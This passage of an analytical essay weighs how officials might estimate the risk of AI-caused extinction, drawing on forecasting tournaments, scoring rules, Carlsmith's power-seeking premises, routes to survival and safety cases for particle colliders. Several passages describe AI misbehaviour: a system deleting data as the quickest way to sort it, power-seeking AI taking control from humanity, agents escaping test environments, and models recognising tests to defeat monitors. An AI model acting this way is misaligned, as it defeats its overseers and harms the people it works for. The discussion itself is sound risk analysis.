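Attempts to do the same for AI often start from the human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, describes the best-known model of this kind, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain performs, projected when AI developers would have enough computing power to match it, and got a median date of around 2050 for human-level AI. Analysts who later updated such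 models with newer trends got dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of ten or more, so the projected date can vary widely even if the arithmetic is correct. A model could also predict the date correctly without giving officials any information about whether people would keep control.

### Judgement and the 2022 tournament

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. The most thorough attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and then spent months in teams trying to persuade one another.

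Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses about other participants' forecasts. Rewarding such guesses is called reciprocal scoring, and it has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it assumes that the best way to predict other people's answers is to think hard about the world. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this for extinction, where there is little evidence to think about and anyone can now copy the medians from 2022.

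The participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of an expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differ by a factor of at least 100. An official who wanted to use these figures would have to decide which group to believe, and then whom to believe within it. The participants' written reasons are not much help. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, participants mostly speculated, as other people do, suggesting for example that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

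Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument neither group had materially persuaded the other. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else would be. The difference between their short-run and long-run forecasts has a more charitable explanation, since a person can consistently expect little danger in the next two years and much more over the century.

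The experts may also have been an unusual group. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* includes figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3% median therefore comes from experts who were willing to spend months debating existential risks, and other experts might have given a different number.

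The wording of a question can matter even more than who is asked. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it first listed rare events, such as death by lightning, then asked people to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed because they were more used to the subject or to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change their estimates 600-fold.

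titotal describes another way to go wrong, which can feel like modesty. A man called Ed knows nothing about volcanoes, and a friend asks him how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next fifty years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Being ignorant of a subject is a reason to be unsure of the probability, but it doesn't make the event likely.

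### Why track records don't settle it

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still deserve trust because of past success. Forecasting contests measure success with scoring rules, and two are especially common. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For someone who says there is an 80% chance of rain:

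| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| Log score (closer to zero is better) | ln 0.8 = −0.22 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |

Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters, F and G, to show how poorly these scores measure skill at forecasting rare events. F and G forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but both must make an enormous number of forecasts before F is 95% likely to have the better score.

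Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so G is usually exactly right. Even on those rare events, G loses very little. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is around 0.01² (one ten-thousandth) on the log score and 0.01³ (one millionth) on the Brier score. Luck moves each individual score far more than that. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed grows with the square of how small the advantage is:

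Log score: 1 ÷ (0.01²)² = 100 million forecasts  
Brier score: 1 ÷ (0.01³)² = 1 trillion forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". The totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either score. If the organisers could ask only about events that rare, about a thousand would be enough.

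Large errors are even easier to catch. Suppose G gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so the result would be evidence that G's estimates were too high.

A track record can't validate forecasts of extinction by AI this way, because nobody can find 300 unrelated events that resemble it. A record on lotteries and lightning strikes would show that a forecaster understands small probabilities, but not that they understand superintelligence. The mathematical argument about track records is therefore weaker than it looks, and it depends on the lack of a reference class of similar events.

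Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the log score pushes estimates upward. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the top of their range. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor explain more precisely that the score rewards forecasters for reporting their average estimate. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. That is also the right figure for deciding whether to take a bet, so it is hard to see it as a bias.

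### The case for estimating anyway

The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that extinction by AI is unprecedented only as a whole. In most scenarios, somebody builds AI more capable than people, the AI has the wrong goals, and a displaced species dies out. Tokson thinks each of these has precedents. AI already beats people in many narrow fields. One system that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted it all because that was the quickest way. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates.

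Splitting the problem up like this helps people who disagree find out which part they disagree about, but it doesn't produce a reliable number. Humans have driven many species to extinction and left many others alive, and invasive animals usually have no plans for the native species. From that record, one person could put the last step at 1% and another at 50%, which would change the final answer fiftyfold. Tokson argues more persuasively that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. But that is an argument for acting without good numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it while still rejecting the numbers.

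Other defenders of forecasting say that the alternative to a number is usually a vague word. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader can't tell whether negligible means one in a thousand or one in a billion. Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing situation. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators disagreed about whether it would. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the probability at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February.

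Putting numbers on beliefs can also reveal inconsistencies. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid, and says that if it happened she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times her original figure. Nobody would have noticed the inconsistency if she had called all three things "very unlikely".

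None of this shows that her corrected estimate would be accurate. It gives experts a good reason to state their numbers when they argue with one another, but a legislature has much less reason to treat those numbers as measurements.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can estimate that risk. A reader who commented on the essay asked how they could know this. The reader also suggested that if governments should prefer policies that help when the risk is negligible, they should check that those policies help when it is high.

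In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by putting the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They say they would be just as strict with anyone who proposed restrictions because the risk was low. This is a coherent view about who has to make the case, but it doesn't establish whether the risk is low or whether restrictions would raise it. They would need a separate argument for the second claim, and that argument would have to overcome the same doubts about prediction. A government that leaves AI companies alone is still relying on the danger being small enough to live with, even if it hasn't written down a probability.

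### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of 172 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians.

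| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but both groups predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasters in an earlier contest had already made the same mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI dangers, reports that in 2021 they expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%.

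Participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and as individuals, neither group did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

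People who already expected fast progress have forecast AI more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two tests of AI ability, somewhat too high on one and too low on two others. Their forecasts were less accurate outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share.

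Nobody can yet score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. But the forecast dates have become much earlier. The median on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023.

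Good forecasters should find it hard to predict which way they will next change their minds, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year ought to choose it now. A shift of 37 years in one direction therefore suggests that the dates in the first forecasts were too late. Surveys, markets and computing models have all moved the same way, which Sarma and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the people behind all three were reacting to the same new AI models and reading one another's forecasts. Not every revision has been toward an earlier date. Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, although his group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made its dates slightly earlier again.

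The survey results are also very sensitive to wording. The researchers who forecast that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap makes sense, because companies take time to adopt new technology, but it is still strange to expect machines to be better than people at everything for two generations before all jobs are automated.

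Experts outside the AI companies still tend to expect slower progress than the companies' leaders do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that nearly all of their panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than those leaders' warnings that superintelligence was close. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

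The same panel answered questions about AGI in April and May 2026, this time with a stricter definition. The AI would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

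The panel also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, using METR's measure of task length. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours. The experts did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. If the length kept doubling every 3.5 months, the rate METR recently estimated, it would go from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months.

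### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the danger?

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk from AI, so officials can't rely on that accuracy to decide whose risk estimates to trust. This is not very surprising. The participants who were most and least worried about AI had given similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions, so the outcomes could do little to show which group was more accurate.

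The errors about capabilities still matter for the superforecasters' low estimate. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI or something comparable would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to about 1%. Their original estimate of 0.38% was low partly because they expected slow progress, and progress has been fast. Anyone who relied on that estimate should now use a higher figure.

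But 1% is still well below the experts' 3%, even though the experts had not been told to suppose anything. Much of the disagreement must therefore be about what goals very capable AI will have once it exists, and whether people could correct it. A test of competition mathematics doesn't measure either, so a forecaster could be wrong about every benchmark and right about extinction, or the reverse. The answers to the next group of tournament questions will not be known until 2030.

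### Forecasts that officials can check

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones. These events are neither unique nor especially rare, so officials have a reason to listen to a forecaster who has predicted several of them correctly. Choosing the milestone is difficult. When they wrote, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Under the detailed rules, a machine could achieve parity by doing well enough in graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% estimate but thought it meant very little for policy.

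A more useful milestone would describe work that matters outside a test, and would have a date and a rule for deciding whether it had happened. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that does more than half of AI research. If either came early, officials who had planned for slow progress would know to reconsider their plans. Checking the second would require figures from inside the companies, and someone to decide what counts as half of research. Forecasts of revenue or unemployment are easier to check, though they may be less informative about danger.

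Officials also need to know what difference a policy would make, which they can't learn from a single probability of catastrophe. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly manage to deflect. The chance of extinction would be close to zero, even though deflecting the asteroid would be essential.

Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts. A legislature considering a bill on AI security could ask forecasters how likely an AI agent is to break out of a company's test environment before the end of 2028 if the bill passes, and how likely if it fails. Only one forecast could be scored, because the bill will either pass or fail. But the difference between the two would estimate the bill's effect, and the legislature could look up the forecasters' earlier forecasts.

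## How do doubts about several premises add up?

An official could think that each of the five assumptions behind superintelligence arguments is probably true and still conclude that catastrophe is unlikely. If all five have to hold and each has an 80% chance, the chance that they all hold is 33% (0.8⁵). At 50% each it is 3%, and at 90% it is 59%. Raising each estimate from 80% to 90% therefore nearly doubles the result, though few people could explain why they chose one figure over the other for a claim about future AI.

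Each percentage also has to be conditional, which means that it assumes the earlier claims are true. For three claims, A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that the bus will be late. If rain had no effect on buses, the chance of both would be 25%. If the bus is late on 90% of rainy days, it is 45%. Premises about AI are connected too. Someone who learned that companies had built very capable AI and could not get its goals right should expect more trouble controlling it than they expect today.

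*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would do for them, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to review the report and give their own figures, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Each figure in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

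| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
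| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not claim much precision for his estimates. When he used the lowest and then the highest probabilities he found plausible for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

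The table is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Multiplying the top three rows gives 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters, so the superforecasters thought it twice as likely as he did that people will have strong reasons to build AI that is hard to make safe. For the bottom three rows, he gets 25% and they get 0.5%, about a fiftieth as much. An official who heard only that superforecasters were less worried might wrongly guess that they doubted the technology. Some of the gap comes from the question of whether losing power to AI would ruin the future, which is largely a matter of ethics rather than forecasting.

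### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. The science needed for powerful AI could prove too hard, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals could be compatible with human survival (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable any system that meant to destroy them (oversight). They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity dies only if all four land tails.

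The table shows the chance that five imaginary people give each route, assuming that the routes above it have failed.

| Route to survival | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The science is too hard | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Humanity bans the research | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
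| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that all four fail | 0.01% | 6% | 22% | 48% | 66% |

The strong optimist gives each route nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of 6,561.

The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. His first premise is roughly the failure of the first route, and his fifth is roughly the failure of oversight, so a person with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from either list for the same period. But most people's beliefs aren't that consistent, and when they are unsure they tend to give a probability near 50%. Giving 50% to every premise yields a total of about 1.6% with six premises and 6% with four.

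The two lists also treat omitted possibilities differently. Carlsmith's total leaves out any takeover that doesn't fit his premises, which is why he calls it a lower bound. The other calculation counts a future in which all four routes fail as a catastrophe, even if something nobody thought of would have saved people. Cappelen and colleagues accept that one could add a line for other ways to survive.

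The estimates also cover different periods. Carlsmith's stops at 2070, while the survival routes have to work for thousands of years. A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% between 2021 and 2070, but to 63% over a thousand years. Two people could therefore agree about the danger in any given year and still publish very different estimates.

Cappelen and colleagues chose their framing partly to shift the burden of proof. A sceptic who calls stories about destruction speculative must also defend a story about how humanity survives. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that one of the first two routes works, she can keep the chance of catastrophe below 5% only by being more than 90% confident that alignment or oversight will work if those two routes fail. Asking her for these probabilities is a fair test of whether her views are consistent. But her failure to name a route to survival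 is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. Carlsmith, for example, thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more spread and use of nuclear weapons than the world has seen.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the number was much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that he reverses the framing by treating catastrophe as something that any one of several failures could cause, so survival requires everything to go right. If survival requires clearing five independent hurdles, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of catastrophe is 97%. If catastrophe instead requires five things to go wrong, each with an independent 50% chance, it is 3%. The official has to decide which model is closer to the truth before interpreting the percentages, and that depends on whether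 a single failure would be recoverable.

### Does splitting up an argument lower the estimate?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%.

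Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to argue that people should never estimate probabilities this way. Forecasters find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier stages have gone through, because if Trump has won four stages, they were wrong about him. The outcome may also not require every stage. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won so many delegates that the fight at the convention, Silver's sixth stage, never happened. Since people dislike giving extreme probabilities, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

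People do make these mistakes, but they make them when choosing the numbers. The product rule itself is true, as a reader noted in reply to *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a former participant in a large forecasting project, who said its top forecasters used the method all the time.

Pessimists can also misuse arguments with many stages. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* is a dialogue in which a pessimist says that two dozen things will change once AI becomes stronger than people, and that engineers can't get them all right on the first try. The optimist points out that if the changes are independent, even a 95% chance of getting each one right gives only a 29% chance of getting them all right. A 90% chance overall would require 99.6% on each, which sounds absurdly confident. But the same reasoning would have implied that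 nobody could build an AI that makes attractive pictures, since it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Those problems turned out to be related, so progress on one helped with the others. It is better to argue about whether the problems of controlling AI are related in the same way than about how many there are.

Long lists of ways for something to happen can mislead too. If there are ten separate routes to a disaster and each has a 1% chance, the total is 10%. Someone who rounds each up to 5%, which still sounds modest, gets 50%. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* notes that people rarely do this sum openly and instead just say there are many ways for things to go wrong, leaving the listener to feel that the total must be large.

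The opposite danger is a story that runs its stages together. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 includes propaganda, constant surveillance, mass unemployment and a cyberattack on three continents. Each detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told, so readers who judge its likelihood by how vividly they can imagine it will probably overestimate it. Carlsmith makes this point in defence of his six premises, since an argument with only one or two claims still depends on every assumption within them.

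Two groups have estimated the risk both directly and by estimating each step. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave 1% when asked directly, five times the product of their median estimates for the steps. In Bates's survey of 42 people, described in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the direct answers averaged 23.2%, while the average answers for each step multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

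Splitting did go with lower estimates, as Yudkowsky would expect, but some of the gap probably comes from averaging each step across a group before multiplying. This can lower the result even when nobody makes a psychological error. If one person gives two premises 90% each and another gives both 10%, their individual products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The group's average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives only 25%.

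### Averaging people who disagree

Officials who consult several experts also have to combine the final answers. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, there are two common ways to average them:

Arithmetic mean: (10% + 0.1%) ÷ 2 = 5.05%  
Geometric mean: √(10% × 0.1%) = 1%

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts is correct and the official has no idea which. The risk is then equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, which makes 5.05% overall. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are roughly guessing the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

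One optimist can greatly lower the geometric mean. If the second expert says one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, but the geometric mean drops to about one in three million. An official who uses the geometric mean should have good reason to believe that anyone can know a probability that small.

Bates, who has a background in health economics, argues that any single average hides important information. His survey asked for the probabilities of steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody invents artificial general intelligence. He treated the spread of answers at each step as a range of possible true values, and drew combinations of values from those ranges. His best estimate of the risk was 1.6%, and he concluded that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

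Suppose, for example, that a risk depends on two steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. The risk is 9% or less in three of the four cases, because one low probability is enough to make the product low, but the average risk is 25%.

The main objection to using Bates's 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe is that it describes a typical simulated world, while someone who doesn't know which world they are in faces the average risk across all of them. Similarly, a person playing Russian roulette with a randomly chosen gun still faces a substantial risk if most of the guns are empty but the rest are fully loaded. If the steps vary independently, the average risk equals the product of the average answers, which was 18.7%.

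The independence assumption is also doubtful. If AI that is hard to align is also hard to stop, high values will occur together more often and the average will rise. The method also treats disagreement between 42 survey respondents as a measure of how the world might vary, though some of them may have been mistaken or understood the questions differently. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* acknowledges that some questions were ambiguous and that the result holds only under "quite specific structural assumptions", chiefly that catastrophe requires every step, an assumption Soares would reject.

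Bates doesn't think a 1.6% risk is negligible, and says he would think very hard before donating bone marrow if it carried that risk of death. He recommends spending more on finding out whether this is a high-risk or a low-risk world. The objections don't undermine this advice, since it would be valuable to know which of the two we are in.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the list of premises is a sensible description of the problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for dropping that assumption. X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound:

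P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1%.

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possible flaw. Refining the report's calculation until it gave one in a trillion would only lower the total to about 10 in a million. It would be more useful to have someone who didn't work on the report look for mistakes.

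Suppose the official thinks an alarming argument is as likely to be sound as unsound. The chance of catastrophe is 90% if the argument is sound and 1% if it is not.

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.455

Doubt roughly halves the estimate, from 90% to about 46%, but that is still high enough to cause concern. To get below 5%, the official would have to be more than 95% sure that the argument was unsound. The mere possibility that its proponents are wrong does not justify that much confidence.

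Doubt about an argument matters most when its estimate is extreme. A flaw in the argument could move a less extreme estimate, such as Carlsmith's original 5%, in either direction. He worries that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, which would lower the estimate, but his list of premises could also have missed routes to disaster, which would raise it.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that medical journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many wrong papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the background theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactivity. It can also be a simple mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because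 one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

Nobody knows how to choose a number for the risk if the argument is flawed. In the safety report example, changing it from 1% to one in 100,000 lowers the total from 11 in a million back to about one in a million. Critics have also complained that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. The formula is useful only where somebody can describe how the harm would happen.

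### Particle colliders and the first atomic bomb

Physicists have faced this problem with real experiments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists who analysed the collider's safety replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time. If those collisions made dangerous strange matter, some of it would end up in stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The physicists put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

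The argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw, far larger than the risk it was supposed to rule out. It did contain a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and got a risk below one in a trillion a year. The conclusion was right, but its supporters were lucky that the flaw didn't overturn it.

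Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded with three arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped, yet the Earth is still here. If it were both stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter or black holes like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The conclusion that the collider is safe would be wrong only if all three arguments failed.

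Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The layers are impressive, but it is hard to believe that any group of people makes mistakes that rarely. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and that the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the case was flawed would still have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown that it was, and asked for more work. CERN went ahead without disaster, though that would reassure Tegmark and Bostrom less than most people.

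The builders of the atomic bomb had a less well-supported argument. Some of them wondered whether the first explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, might ignite the atmosphere. Three physicists studied this and found it very unlikely. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that they concluded their report, dated 1946, a year after the test, by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

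The Los Alamos physicists were right that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, designers at the same laboratory predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An official who knew only about Trinity would trust the laboratory's calculations more than an official who also knew about Castle Bravo would.

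Häggström sees a similarity between the Trinity report and the report OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that further research was needed. The company released it anyway. The probabilities may have been very different, but in both cases the people who wanted to go ahead also judged whether the remaining doubt was acceptable.

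The best argument for the safety of particle colliders is that nature has been running the same experiment for billions of years. AI companies can't say that about their models, but they could still layer several safety arguments, as the case for colliders did. A company might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that it would not use the ability if it had it, and that monitors would stop it if it tried. Combining these arguments adds protection only to the extent that they can fail separately. If all three rely on tests that the model can recognise, that single flaw could defeat them all.

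## Does a small chance of an enormous loss justify a large cost?

An official may doubt most of the premises and still think there is a small probability that everyone dies. Governments routinely deal with small probabilities of death in rules about car seats or drinking water, usually by putting a price on the risk.

American agencies call this price the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average this would save one life, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate these figures by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department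 of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

An official can apply the same price to extinction with a break-even analysis, which means working out how large a policy's effect must be for its benefit to equal its cost. For a $10 billion programme that protects 340 million Americans:

Value of everyone's lives: 340 million × $10 million = $3.4 quadrillion  
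Break-even reduction in risk: $10 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 3 in a million

The $3.4 quadrillion is more than a century of American output, but nobody has to pay it. The programme costs each American about $29. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death should be willing to pay about $29 to avoid a 3-in-a-million risk. The same rate is less reliable for large risks, because it implies that people would pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance of death, and most people don't have that much.

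The $3.4 quadrillion also excludes people outside the United States and people not yet born. It covers only deaths, so it omits a takeover in which AI systems ruled over living people, an outcome that Turner's one-in-three estimate includes. Including these losses would make the programme easier to justify. However, agencies discount benefits that arrive later, which makes it harder to justify. If the catastrophe would happen in ten years and the agency discounts at 7% a year, the break-even reduction rises to about 6 in a million.

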